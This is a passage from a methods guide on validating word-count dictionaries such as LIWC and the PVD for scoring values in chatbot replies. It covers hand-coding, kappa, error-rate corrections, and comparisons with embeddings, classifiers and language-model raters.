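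The requests became more frequent until mid-afternoon, then continued at about 552 an hour while the total number of messages fell. When Pury removed the requests, the correlation between anger and time of day dropped from .84 to .20. Anger words were still about twice as common after the first attack as before it, so part of the effect was real, but the computer's requests had produced most of the steady rise. The original researchers accepted the correction for anger in a reply quoted in Pacific Standard's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed*, and noted that their findings for sadness and anxiety were unaffected.

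Pury found the mistake by reading anger words in context and looking for repeats. A researcher comparing chatbots needs to do the same for each model separately, because averaging the models' error rates would hide differences between them.

### Counting attention instead of approval

Another defence of dictionaries is that many of these supposed errors aren't errors. In their paper's subtitle, Ponizovskiy and colleagues describe the PVD as a tool for investigating "references to" values, and Tausczik and Pennebaker treat content words as a sign of what people are paying attention to. If a dictionary is meant to measure attention to security, then "The quarry is safe" and "The quarry isn't safe" should get the same score, because both writers are thinking about safety.

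Some evidence supports this defence. In the preliminary test on the PVD essays, adjusting for words such as "not" and "very" slightly weakened the match with writers' questionnaire answers. This result doesn't support the idea that correcting for negation would make the PVD a better measure of people's values.

The defence also applies to part of the deskmate example. Ye and colleagues base their method on the theory that people's values affect what they notice. By that theory, a pupil who calls a deskmate friendly may be showing that friendliness matters to them, and the PVD was not entirely wrong to count the word. The hit for "money" is harder to defend this way, since almost anyone would notice money on the ground.

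Attention can also explain dictionary matches in text that rejects tradition or weighs several values, because the writer did consider those values. It can't explain matches on the wrong sense of a word, since a heater that needs more power has nothing to do with status or control. It also can't explain why the counts miss implied values, because someone who ropes off the deep end of a pool is paying close attention to safety without using the word. In a chatbot's reply, much of the attention is the user's, because the user chose the subject.

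Researchers who rely on this defence must also limit their conclusions to attention. They can report that one chatbot mentions tradition more often than another in answers to the same questions, but not that it is more traditional.

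## Testing the dictionary on a sample of the replies

Error rates from a cancer support group or an extremist forum can't show how well a dictionary works on a chatbot's replies, so the researcher has to test it on the replies themselves before reporting any result. Many researchers skip this step. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 27 papers from leading journals that used language models as measuring instruments. For eight of the measurements, researchers judged the model's labels against those of a ready-made tool such as LIWC, and for six of those eight they had not checked the tool on their own material.

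### The words behind the score

The easiest check is to list, for each model, the words that produced the hits in each category, with the most frequent first. The Dictionary Workbench in LIWC can report the average frequency of every word on a list, which shows when a few words account for most of the hits.

*Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) scored over a billion tweets and compared the results with surveys of well-being in 1,208 American counties. Counties with higher positive-emotion scores were slightly less happy (a correlation of −.13). The words "lol", "love" and "good" supplied about a quarter of the hits for positive emotion, and removing them from the list changed the correlation to +.13.

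The next step is to read the ten most common words in context, using 20 random hits for each word from each model. This takes an afternoon and reveals most stock phrases and words counted in the wrong sense. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought*, Pury noticed the rebooting computer in the pager messages because Excel displays messages line by line, whereas LIWC gives only totals.

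Reading the replies can also tempt a researcher to delete only the words that spoil a result. A 2015 study linked the language of tweets to deaths from heart disease in American counties. At first, use of the words on its positive-relationships list was associated with more deaths, contrary to the hypothesis. The researchers read some tweets containing "love", found that most were about loving things rather than people, and removed the word from the list.

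Brown and Coyne (2018), in *Does Twitter language reliably predict heart disease?*, did the same with "hate", which supplied 41.6% of the hits on the negative-relationship list, compared with 35.8% for "love" on the positive one. Without "hate", the correlation between negative-relationship words and heart disease fell from .107 to −.005. Brown and Coyne had no access to the tweets, so they couldn't tell whether "hate" should be removed. A fair rule for removing words has to be set before anyone reads the sample, and it has to apply even when the results are welcome. One such rule is to delete any word that is wrong in more than half of its hits.

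### Coding a sample by hand

People have to read a random sample of replies from every model or condition in the study, including replies with no hits, because a list of hits doesn't show what the dictionary missed.

The coders need a written codebook, and its question must match the claim the researcher wants to make. Coders will answer "Does this reply mention safety?" differently from "Does this reply treat safety as important?", and a dictionary may match their answers to one question much better than to the other. Desai and colleagues also recommend training the coders, having several people code each text, and discussing disagreements.

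*The As-If Machine* (2026) checked labels from a language model with a design that would work equally well for a dictionary. The raters had three practice rounds of 20 responses each. Then, with the codebook fixed, two people independently coded 200 new responses without seeing the automatic labels. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to women describing coercive control, also hid from its coders which system had written each reply. This is sensible because a coder who expects one chatbot to be cautious may find caution in its replies.

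Percentage agreement between coders can mislead, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders agree on 85% of replies. If each says "yes" to about half of them, chance agreement is about .50 and kappa is .70. If each says "yes" to only 10%, chance agreement is .82 and kappa is .17. The kappa to report is the one calculated before the coders discuss their disagreements. If it is low, the codebook is probably too vague, and no dictionary can match a standard that the coders don't share. The remedy is to rewrite the codebook and code a new sample.

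Rare categories need a different sample. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, looked for posts in which AI agents made strong claims about agents as a group. Only 5.7% of the posts did, so a random sample of 100 would have contained about six. They therefore checked 50 posts with the label and 50 without, and warn that the resulting kappas don't describe the whole collection.

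When a dictionary flags only a small share of replies, a sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies overstates recall unless the researcher weights each group by its share of all replies. Suppose a dictionary flags 5% of all replies, and coders read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones. They judge that 70 of the flagged replies and 4 of the unflagged ones express the category. Unweighted recall is 70 out of 74, or .95. But unflagged replies are 19 times as common as flagged ones. Correct flags make up 3.5% of all replies (.05 × .70) and misses make up 3.8% (.95 × .04), so weighted recall is only .48.

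### From the errors to a corrected rate

The next example uses a common category, care, and an ordinary random sample of 200 replies from one chatbot. The researcher flags every reply that contains a word from a care list. Two coders read the 200 replies and settle their disagreements. The results below are invented.

| | Coders see care | Coders see no care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 52 | 28 | 80 |
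| Not flagged | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 92 | 108 | 200 |

Three figures summarise the table. *Specificity* is the share of replies without care that the list correctly leaves unflagged.

precision = 52 / 80 = .65

recall = 52 / 92 = .57

specificity = 80 / 108 = .74

The precision depends on only 80 flagged replies, so its 95% confidence interval is wide:

.65 ± 1.96 × √(.65 × .35 / 80) = about .55 to .75

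The interval should be wider still if several of the 80 replies answer the same prompt. Since 46% of these replies express care, picking replies at random would give a precision of .46, so the dictionary's .65 is only .19 better than chance.

The list flags 40% of the replies, while the coders find care in 46%. The two rates are close only because the 28 wrong flags offset most of the 40 misses. The standard correction comes from the formula for the share flagged in the example of models A and B. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how to solve it for the true share, which gives an estimator that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

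corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

= (.400 + .741 − 1) / (.565 + .741 − 1) = .141 / .306 = .46

Within the coded sample, the formula only reproduces the coders' own count. It is meant for the thousands of replies that nobody has read, where its denominator, Youden's *J*, becomes important. *J* is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one that flags replies regardless of their content.

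With a *J* of .31, a real difference of 10 percentage points between two models shrinks to about 3 points in the flagged rates, even if the list makes the same errors on both. Dividing by .31 restores the difference but also more than triples the noise. If the list flagged 38% of the unread replies instead of 40%, the corrected rate would drop from 46% to 39%. Even with unlimited unread replies, the corrected rate would have a margin of about 21 points either way, because the error rates come from only 200 coded replies. The coders' simple count of 46% has a margin of about 7 points, so it is the better estimate with a list this weak.

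Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a method called PPI++ more dependable than the 1978 formula. It starts from the coders' count and adjusts it slightly:

estimate = coders' rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in all replies − flagged rate in the sample)

The multiplier λ (lambda) is small when the list is poor. In this example the best value is about .32, and a flagged rate of 38% in all the replies gives an estimate of 45%. Running the care list on extra replies, no matter how many, would improve the estimate only about as much as coding 20 more by hand.

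### Why each model needs its own error rates

Error rates found by coding one model's replies may not apply to other models. In the earlier example, models A and B expressed care equally often, but the list wrongly flagged more of B's replies. The table shows how the choice of error rates affects the gap between A and B.

| Error rates used in the correction | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
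| None (raw flagged rate) | 21.5% | 32% | 10.5 points |
| Model A's for both | 30% | 49% | 19 points |
| The average of the two | 19% | 41% | 22 points |
| Each model's own | 30% | 30% | None |

Correcting with shared error rates roughly doubles the false gap. The corrected figures are also more likely to mislead than the raw ones, because readers will assume the correction fixed the problem.

Fiedler found a worse case in real data. A language model marked the answers of two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but under the 1978 formula with shared error rates, its estimated accuracy was 33 points *lower*, with a confidence interval from −49 to −19. With separate error rates, the interval included the true difference but ran from −64 to +53. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the gap at about 15 points. The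 marker had a *J* of only .09 on Gemma's answers. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a formula that gives a better-looking result.

Unequal error rates can distort comparisons of topics or users as well as models. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) examined a program that detects toxic comments with 92% accuracy. It wrongly flagged comments more often when they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. Its labels showed slightly less toxicity in comments with more likes, but human labels showed no such link. They extend the argument to dictionaries. Of 48 studies they reviewed, 85% reported figures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for misclassification.

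The error rates must also describe the same unit as the rate they correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automatic checks on customer-service agents, points out that its recall figure is calculated over types of fault, while the formula requires recall calculated over conversation turns. Likewise, the precision that Schwartz and colleagues measured for LIWC's emotion lists applies to single words, so it can't correct the share of replies that a list flags.

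### Changing one thing at a time

Hand-coding measures how often a dictionary errs, and making small edits to real replies helps explain why. Twenty or thirty replies are enough, and each edit should change only one thing.

One test is to negate a sentence. On the short list from the job example, "The quarry is safe" scores 25% for security and "The quarry is not safe" scores 20%, only because it is one word longer. This is a failure if the score is used to support a claim about approval of security, but not if the claim is about attention to it.

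One test is to paraphrase a reply without the listed words. For example, changing "Diving there is a danger" to "Diving there could kill you" lowers the score from 20% to zero. Removing the listed word guarantees that fall, so coders need to check whether the new version still shows a concern for safety. In a fairer test, someone who has never seen the list rewrites whole replies in their own words. If the scores then change a great deal but the coders' judgments don't, the dictionary is mostly measuring phrasing.

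Rescoring the text without the dominant word shows whether that word accounts for a difference between models. Suppose security words make up 1.0% of one model's text and 0.7% of another's, and "safe" accounts for 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points of those totals. Without "safe", both models score 0.5%. The first model just writes "safe" more often, which is much less interesting than a difference in values.

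Scoring the same replies with a second dictionary tests whether a result depends on the word list. The PVD's security list and LIWC's risk list cover similar concepts, so if a difference between models appears with one and reverses with the other, it needs an explanation before it goes into a paper. Simmons's loyalty results would have failed this test because they changed direction with the choice of dictionary.

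### When a category fails

No fixed threshold separates a good category from a bad one, but the researcher can set a standard before seeing the results. It is reasonable to reject a category if its precision is no better than picking replies at random, if its error rates clearly differ between models and the researcher hasn't corrected for the difference, or if one word produces the whole finding. Many lists will meet this standard. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) checked keyword lists for wages and labour against human decisions on 600 examples. The lists balanced precision and recall better overall than a language model did, though the language model was more precise.

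Dropping a category that fails is the simplest response, and usually the right one if the study has others to rely on. The paper should still report the dropped category, because readers can't judge nine successful categories without knowing that the researcher tried forty.

Editing the list can work when a few words cause most of the errors. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), a study of teenagers' posts about AI, shows how to find such words by reporting precision for each keyword, from 100% for "ChatGPT" (48 of 48 posts) to 75% for "AI-generated" (3 of 4). After adding terms that the first list had missed, the researchers reapplied the list to the 297 posts that people had already coded and obtained a precision of .915 and a recall of .855. Those figures may be too high, since errors from the pilot had guided the changes. LIWC's developers warn that a list fitted to one set of texts may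 not work on another. An edited list should therefore be tested on a fresh sample, with new prompts as well as new replies.

Editing the word lists also has limits. Removing ambiguous words from LIWC's emotion lists helped Schwartz and colleagues, but a stricter cut left fewer than a quarter of the original hits and lowered precision by about two percentage points. Cha and Kim revised their word lists for news events twice, but precision was still only 50% to 60% in hand-checked samples. They then used the lists only to find candidate posts and screened those with a language model, which rejected about half.

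Feuerriegel, Maarouf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Using natural language processing to analyse text data in behavioural science* against confusing words with the concepts they stand for. Researchers can avoid this with no extra work by narrowing the claim to "This model used more words from the care list", which remains true even if the list is a poor measure of care.

Some claims are only about which of two groups of texts scores higher, and these need a different check. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, Van Nuenen (2026) used word lists to compare relationship advice from Reddit users and four language models. Two coders read 50 pairs of human and model replies and judged which reply in each pair was more certain, more in favour of leaving the partner and more therapeutic in tone. When both saw a clear difference, they chose the same reply in 24 of 25 cases for certainty, 20 of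 20 for leaving and 44 of 44 for tone. This agreement between the coders is strong evidence that readers can see the differences, but a full test would also count how often the word lists picked the same reply as the coders.

### What a report must state

Another person can judge or repeat the work if the report gives:

- the dictionary and its version, with every edit and the reason for it
- the model versions, dates, prompts and settings, along with the cleaning rules and scoring formula
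- the most frequent words in each category for each model, with their share of the hits and the share of all words that the dictionary recognises
- the codebook, how the researcher drew the sample, what the coders could see, and their kappa before discussion
- all four counts for each model (correct flags, wrong flags, misses and correct non-flags), from which a reader can work out every other figure
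- whether the rates are raw or corrected, by which formula, and with what confidence intervals
- every category that failed or that the researcher dropped

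## Word counts compared with embeddings, classifiers and language-model raters

A researcher whose security list fails these checks can narrow the claim or score the replies by another method. The main alternatives are to use embeddings to compare a reply's meaning with that of a word list, to train a classifier on replies that people have labelled, or to have a language model rate each reply. All of them could detect the concern for safety in "Rope off the deep end and hire a lifeguard", which the short security list scores at zero. They need more preparation or computing than a word count, and most make it harder to see where a score came from.

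### Comparing vectors instead of matching words

Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings (lists of numbers, also called vectors). To score a reply for security, a researcher embeds every word on the security list, averages the results into a single vector for the category, and embeds the reply with the same network. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cosine similarity = sum of the products of matching numbers / (length of one vector × length of the other)

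Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the security vector is (4, 3) and the reply's is (3, 4), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = .96. If the reply's vector is (−3, 4), the similarity is 0, which means the two are unrelated.

Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, describe a more detailed version called construct-text similarity. It splits the text into clauses, compares each clause with each entry on the list, and keeps the highest similarity. One clause about a lifeguard can then give a long reply a high score, whereas averaging would dilute that clause's effect. But a reply with more clauses has more chances of a close match, so a wordy chatbot tends to score higher. Comparing replies of similar length reduces this effect.

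Similarity scoring can match synonyms missing from a word list, but it still has trouble with context. "The quarry is safe" and "The quarry isn't safe" will usually get similar vectors because they are about the same thing. Construct-text similarity is at least fairly easy to check, because the program can print the clause and the list entry that produced the score.

### Training a classifier

A classifier learns from texts that people have labelled. A program turns each text into numbers, such as word counts or an embedding, and finds the weights that best reproduce the labels. The researcher then tests the classifier on other labelled texts before running it on the unlabelled ones. *Fine-tuning* also adjusts the internal weights of an existing language model, such as BERT, and usually requires thousands of labelled texts.

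A classifier can use dictionary scores as its input. Low and colleagues trained classifiers on LIWC-22 scores and on scores from the Suicide Risk Lexicon, a dictionary of 49 risk factors that GPT-4 Turbo drafted and clinicians checked. The task was to recognise the subject of crisis-line conversations (13 subjects, such as bullying or grief) and of Reddit posts from 11 support forums. The table shows the probability that each method scored a random text on the subject higher than a random text on another subject, where .50 is chance.

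| Method | Labelled texts per subject | Crisis line | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC-22 | 100 | .69 | .80 |
| LIWC-22 | 4,000 | .82 | .90 |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 100 | .74 | .84 |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 4,000 | .86 | .93 |
| Construct-text similarity | None | .82 | .83 |
| Gemma 7B as rater | None | .82 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o as rater | None | Not tested | .91 |

This is the best result for dictionaries in any of the comparisons here, but they came first only after a classifier had learned from 4,000 labelled texts how much weight to give each category. The result therefore doesn't show how well plain word counting works. Subjects such as eating disorders also have distinctive vocabularies, which suits word lists. Both language models are old, and the researchers replaced unreadable answers (about 3% of cases) with random scores, which probably lowered the models' results a little.

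Low and colleagues also tested each method on single phrases that clinicians considered obvious signs of a problem. The LIWC classifier trained on 4,000 crisis conversations recognised 77% of the phrases, and construct-text similarity with only one phrase per subject recognised 51%, although both had scored .82 on the conversations. A method can therefore sort typical texts well and still miss plain statements that are rare in the test set. The Suicide Risk Lexicon recognised 99%, but the phrases came from its own list.

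Values are harder to recognise than topics. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested classifiers and language models on 14,569 sentences from English news articles and political manifestos, using the 19 narrower Schwartz values. The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall. A small fine-tuned classifier scored .260 when it saw only the sentence, .285 when it also saw the surrounding article, and .314 when it also received short notes on how the values differ. The best language model was hundreds of times larger but scored .241.

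The comparison favours the classifier, which had trained on 44,758 sentences from the same collection and could learn its annotators' habits. The language models were given definitions but no examples, and all three were well behind the current best. Even so, .314 is a low score, and no method reached .18 for humility and two other values. Either approach is likely to make many errors when labelling the values in single sentences of a chatbot's reply.

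A classifier trained on news may also do worse on chatbot replies, which often contain bullet points, disclaimers and second-person advice. To use one safely, a researcher has to label some of the replies in the study, which is already much of the work of hand-coding.

### Asking a language model to rate the text

A language-model rater needs no training examples. The researcher writes a prompt that defines the construct, describes each point on the scale and specifies the form of the answer, then adds one reply to the prompt and records the model's rating. For the quarry study, the researcher might ask the model to rate how much importance the reply gives to safety, from 0 (none) to 4 (it overrides everything else). The definition should match the human coders' codebook, and the prompt shouldn't reveal which chatbot wrote the reply.

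The largest comparison with dictionaries is by Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024), in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*. They used 47,925 tweets and news headlines in 12 languages, which people had annotated for sentiment, specific emotions, offensiveness or moral foundations. Ratings from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo correlated with the annotators' judgements at .59 to .77, compared with .20 to .30 for scores from English-language dictionaries. The GPT models did nearly as well as several leading fine-tuned classifiers, and sometimes better.

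Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation in people's judgements that each method accounted for, which was 4% to 9% for the dictionaries and 35% to 59% for the GPT models. But tweets and headlines are too short for word counts to work well. A dictionary would probably do better on a hundred pooled chatbot replies, although a language-model rater might too.

*Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) used longer texts and a newer model. For 15 days, 279 Korean call-centre workers recorded spoken accounts of their mood and stress three times a day, averaging 98 words a day. GPT-5.2 rated each day's transcript on 13 features. LIWC-22 scored an English translation, because LIWC has no current Korean version.

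The two methods agreed well on social references (a correlation of .79) and work (.72), moderately on negative emotion (.38), and hardly at all on time pressure (.15) and anxiety (.08). Agreement was highest for subjects with their own vocabulary, such as colleagues and customers. The LIWC category paired with time pressure matched words in 99.6% of the transcripts, probably because anyone describing a morning at work mentions time, whether or not they were rushed.

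Low agreement doesn't show which method is wrong, so Jeong and colleagues also compared both with the workers' own daily stress ratings. Background information about the workers, such as age, personality and depressive symptoms, explained 13.2% of the variation in stress. Adding the LIWC scores raised this to 16.9%, while adding GPT-5.2's ratings instead raised it to 30.4%. Adding both raised it to 31.3%, so LIWC explained only 0.9 percentage points more than GPT-5.2's ratings did without it. Three clinicians who didn't know which method had produced each profile preferred GPT-5.2's in 84% of 312 decisions, although they were judging the transcripts on which the methods disagreed most.

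Some of this advantage comes from the study's design. Translation put LIWC at a disadvantage, and some of its results changed when the researchers repeated the translation with another model. Workers also described their stress aloud just before rating it, so the recordings contained nearly direct evidence of the ratings. But LIWC was applied to the same recordings, and a method that can't use such direct evidence is unlikely to do better with subtler text.

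### Generative Psychometrics for Values

Ye and colleagues designed the most elaborate alternative to value dictionaries, Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV). It scores a text in four steps:

1. A program cuts the text into segments, and a language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo in their study) turns each segment into short statements that make sense on their own.
2. ValueLlama, a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned for this purpose, estimates the probability that a statement is relevant to a particular value. GPV ignores the statement for that value unless the probability is above .5.
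3. For each relevant statement, ValueLlama estimates the probabilities that it supports the value, opposes it or does neither. The statement's score is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition. If "neither" is the likeliest answer, the statement gets no score.
4. The text's score for the value is the average of its statements' scores.

Here is how GPV might score a short quarry reply for security, with invented probabilities.

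| Statement | Relevant | Supports | Opposes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town should rope off the deep end and hire a lifeguard. | .96 | .93 | .02 | .91 |
| Adults should decide for themselves how far out to swim. | .62 | .12 | .61 | −.49 |
| The old pump house would make a good café. | .04 | | | None |

The reply's score is (.91 − .49) / 2 = .21, because the preference for freedom offsets part of the advice on safety.

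The average also discards how often a value comes up, which the PVD measures by counting words. A reply with ten statements in favour of safety gets about the same GPV score as a reply with one. GPV measures which side a text takes on a value but not how strongly, because its scores are differences between probabilities. "Safety matters slightly to me" is clearly supportive, so it could score close to 1.

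In a test on 200 questionnaire items about values that were not in its training data, ValueLlama judged relevance correctly for 90.0% and support or opposition for 91.5%, compared with 79.8% and 87.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. But questionnaire items are much clearer than ordinary prose, and 146 of the 200 supported the value, so answering "supports" every time would have been right for 73%.

Ye and colleagues then scored 791 blogs with both GPV and the PVD, and grouped the ten values into Schwartz's four broad ones. These are the correlations between the two tools' scores for the same broad value.

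| Broad value | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | .04 | 0.2% |
| Conservation | .07 | 0.5% |
| Openness to change | .04 | 0.1% |
| Self-enhancement | .09 | 0.8% |

The paper describes the correlations as "not strong" but counts them as support for GPV because they are in the direction the theory predicts. They are much too small to support it. With 791 blogs, a correlation has to be about .07 to be statistically significant, and only the one for self-enhancement is clearly above that. GPV's openness score correlated slightly better with the PVD's self-enhancement score (.05) than with the PVD's openness score (.04). The largest correlation in the comparison does fit the theory, since blogs with more openness words on the PVD scored lower on conservation with GPV (−.14), but it amounts to only 2% of shared variance.

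GPV and the PVD can't replace each other, because the correlations between their scores are near zero. A study using one could easily reach a different conclusion from a study using the other on the same text. Noise from the blogs' changing subjects can't fully explain the low correlations, because both tools scored the same blogs, and shared subject matter should have made their scores more similar.

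The correlations don't show whether either tool is wrong. A blogger who attacks tradition every week would score high on tradition with the PVD and low with GPV, and both scores could describe the blog accurately. The correlations also don't show that GPV is the better measure of what bloggers value. PVD scores have at least some modest correlations with writers' own questionnaire answers, whereas the bloggers answered no questionnaire. The evidence that GPV is better than the PVD is mainly the deskmate example. Settling the question would require asking readers, or the bloggers themselves, which values the blogs express.

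GPV's evidence on chatbots is more promising, though it includes no comparison with word counts. Ye and colleagues scored 17 language models' replies to 100 prompts from a safety test and used the scores to predict which of two models was safer. The predictions were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for predictions based on the models' questionnaire answers. However, 17 models is a very small sample, and the GPV scores had an advantage because they came from replies to the safety test's own prompts.

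GPV's scores for the 17 models also matched Schwartz's circle better than questionnaire scores did. The paper presents this as evidence of validity, but ValueLlama may have learned in training how the values relate to one another. If so, the circle could come from the rater rather than the chatbots. Word lists have many faults, but counting security words involves no assumption about whether security should go with conformity.

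### Where language-model raters go wrong

Language-model raters often confuse neighbouring values. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* had 20 models pick the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts that annotators had labelled. The models' first choice matched the annotators' label 68% of the time, and their top three choices included it 89% of the time. About half of the errors went to a neighbouring value on Schwartz's circle, twice the share expected by chance.

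Many of these errors run in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. They labelled 16.5% of the conformity texts as security but only 1.9% of the security texts as conformity. In the quarry study, a chatbot that keeps telling people to obey the signs could therefore be scored as emphasising safety more than it does. Error rates vary widely between raters. One coding model labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma 4 26B, the most accurate, mostly avoided such errors.

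These accuracy figures may be too high. Two models, ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini, chose the reference labels, and the study kept only texts on which they agreed. At least one of the two human annotators supported the label for 95% of the texts, but both did for only 61%.

A rater can also give the right label for the wrong reason. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) argues that agreement with human coders shows reliability, not validity, because the rater and the coders may respond to the same misleading cue. In a speed-dating study that Pita cites, ChatGPT and human raters judged attraction from transcripts. Their ratings correlated .21 to .35 with each other but only about .12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both seem to have read negative words as rejection, although such words were a weak sign of attraction in those conversations.

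Hidden cues are most harmful when they differ between the groups being compared. Pita describes another study in which four language models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For 10 of the 19 codes, the models' errors varied with who was speaking, in some cases enough to reverse a real difference. A classifier trained on the sociologists' codes had this problem with only one code. The same could happen with two chatbots whose styles differ, so a rater, like a dictionary, needs separate error rates for each chatbot.

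Prompt wording also matters, especially for constructs that are hard to recognise. In the studies Pita cites, GPT-4 found only about 15% of the comments that people had labelled as authority when it answered a separate yes-or-no question about each moral foundation. When it saw all the foundations at once, it applied the authority label so often that at most 19% of those labels were correct. Its results for care were stable across these studies, so a rater may work well for one category and badly for another.

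Pita recommends breaking each construct into smaller questions. For care, the questions would be whether the text mentions suffering, whether someone's welfare is at stake and whether the writer takes a stance on it. The rater would quote the words that support each answer, and a published rule would combine the answers. Readers could then see some of how a score was produced, as they can with a word list, but Pita hasn't yet demonstrated the full procedure on data. A quotation also doesn't prove that the rater relied on it. Low and colleagues make the same point about models' explanations of their own scores, which can sound plausible without being true.

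Researchers often skip the checks that would catch these problems. Desai and colleagues found 50 measurements by language models in the 27 papers they examined. For 29 of these, the researchers defined the concept with no more than a word or short phrase, so the measurement depended on the model's interpretation of it. The papers reported no validation for eight of the 50 measurements, and only one kind of validation for 28 of the other 42.

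A rater can also change during a study. Rathje and colleagues found that newer GPT versions matched annotators better than older ones, so a score of 3 from one version may not be equivalent to a 3 from the next. When Jeong and colleagues repeated their ratings with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it ranked the workers almost exactly as GPT-5.2 had (a correlation of .94), but its average scores were consistently different. If they had rated one chatbot with GPT-5.2 and another with Gemini, that offset would have produced a false difference between the chatbots.

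Even a single version of a model can rate the same transcript differently on separate runs. GPT-5.2's ratings were consistent enough for most research, with an average reliability of .94 across runs and a low of .81 for self-focus.

The best protection against version changes is an open-weight model whose files the researcher can keep. In *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues also call for open and interpretable methods and warn against treating language models as a universal solution for text analysis. If only a commercial model is accurate enough, the researcher should rate all the replies within a few days and keep a fixed set of about a hundred to rate again whenever the version changes.

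The last weakness is specific to research on chatbots, where one language model judges another. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took this furthest. One model extracted statements from text that language models had written, another named the values behind them, and ValueLlama scored 33 models on those values. This produced a new set of five values for language models, including social responsibility and rule-following. People had tested the component models in earlier work but had little part in the scoring.

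If all these models shared a bias, such as treating a polite disclaimer as a sign of responsibility, it would look like a finding about chatbots' values. Using a rater from a different company helps with any bias toward its own style, but helps less with assumptions that both companies' models learned from similar training data. Only a sample coded by people provides a check that doesn't depend on another model, and model raters need that check as much as dictionaries do.

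### Choosing and combining methods

Low and colleagues conclude that an existing dictionary is rarely the best choice and recommend language models where feasible. Their advice is right for most questions about what a reply means, such as whether it puts safety before freedom. Dictionaries still make sense for questions about the words themselves, for comparisons with decades of LIWC studies, for private text that can't go to an outside company, and for collections of millions of texts.

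Combining methods often works better than choosing one. A dictionary can find replies that might mention security, and a rater can then judge which of them support it. This saves money, but replies that the dictionary misses never reach the rater, so if the dictionary's recall is .48, the combined recall can't be higher. Running the rater on a few hundred of the replies that the dictionary didn't select shows how much the first step has missed.

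Running both methods on every reply is also useful. When both score one chatbot as more concerned with security, the word list shows which words account for the difference, though both may share the same bias, as Low and colleagues point out. The replies on which the two methods differ most are the first to read, but estimating error rates still requires a random sample.

For a large project, a language-model rater can label several thousand replies to train a small classifier. The classifier takes little compute to run and never changes, but it reproduces the rater's mistakes, so people should label the test set.

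| Method | Cost | Transparency | Repeatability | Sensitivity to context | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Almost none | High: every hit is visible | Exact | None | How often replies mention something |
| Embedding similarity | Low | Medium: the closest clause is visible | Exact if the network is saved | Low | Mentions in words the list lacks |
| Trained classifier | High at first for labelling, then low | High with dictionary scores, low after fine-tuning | Exact if the weights are saved | None with dictionary scores, high after fine-tuning | One construct in a large collection |
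| Language-model rater | A charge or computing time for every reply | Low: explanations may be untrue | Good within a version, uncertain between versions | High | Support, opposition and priorities |
| Dictionary, then rater | Medium | Medium | As for the rater | High, but only for flagged replies | Rare categories in a large collection |
| Dictionary and rater on every reply | Slightly more than the rater | Medium: the words help explain a difference | Exact for the counts only | High for the ratings | Comparing chatbots on a value |
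| Rater's labels, then classifier | Medium at first, then low | Low | Exact once trained | High after fine-tuning | Tracking chatbots over months |
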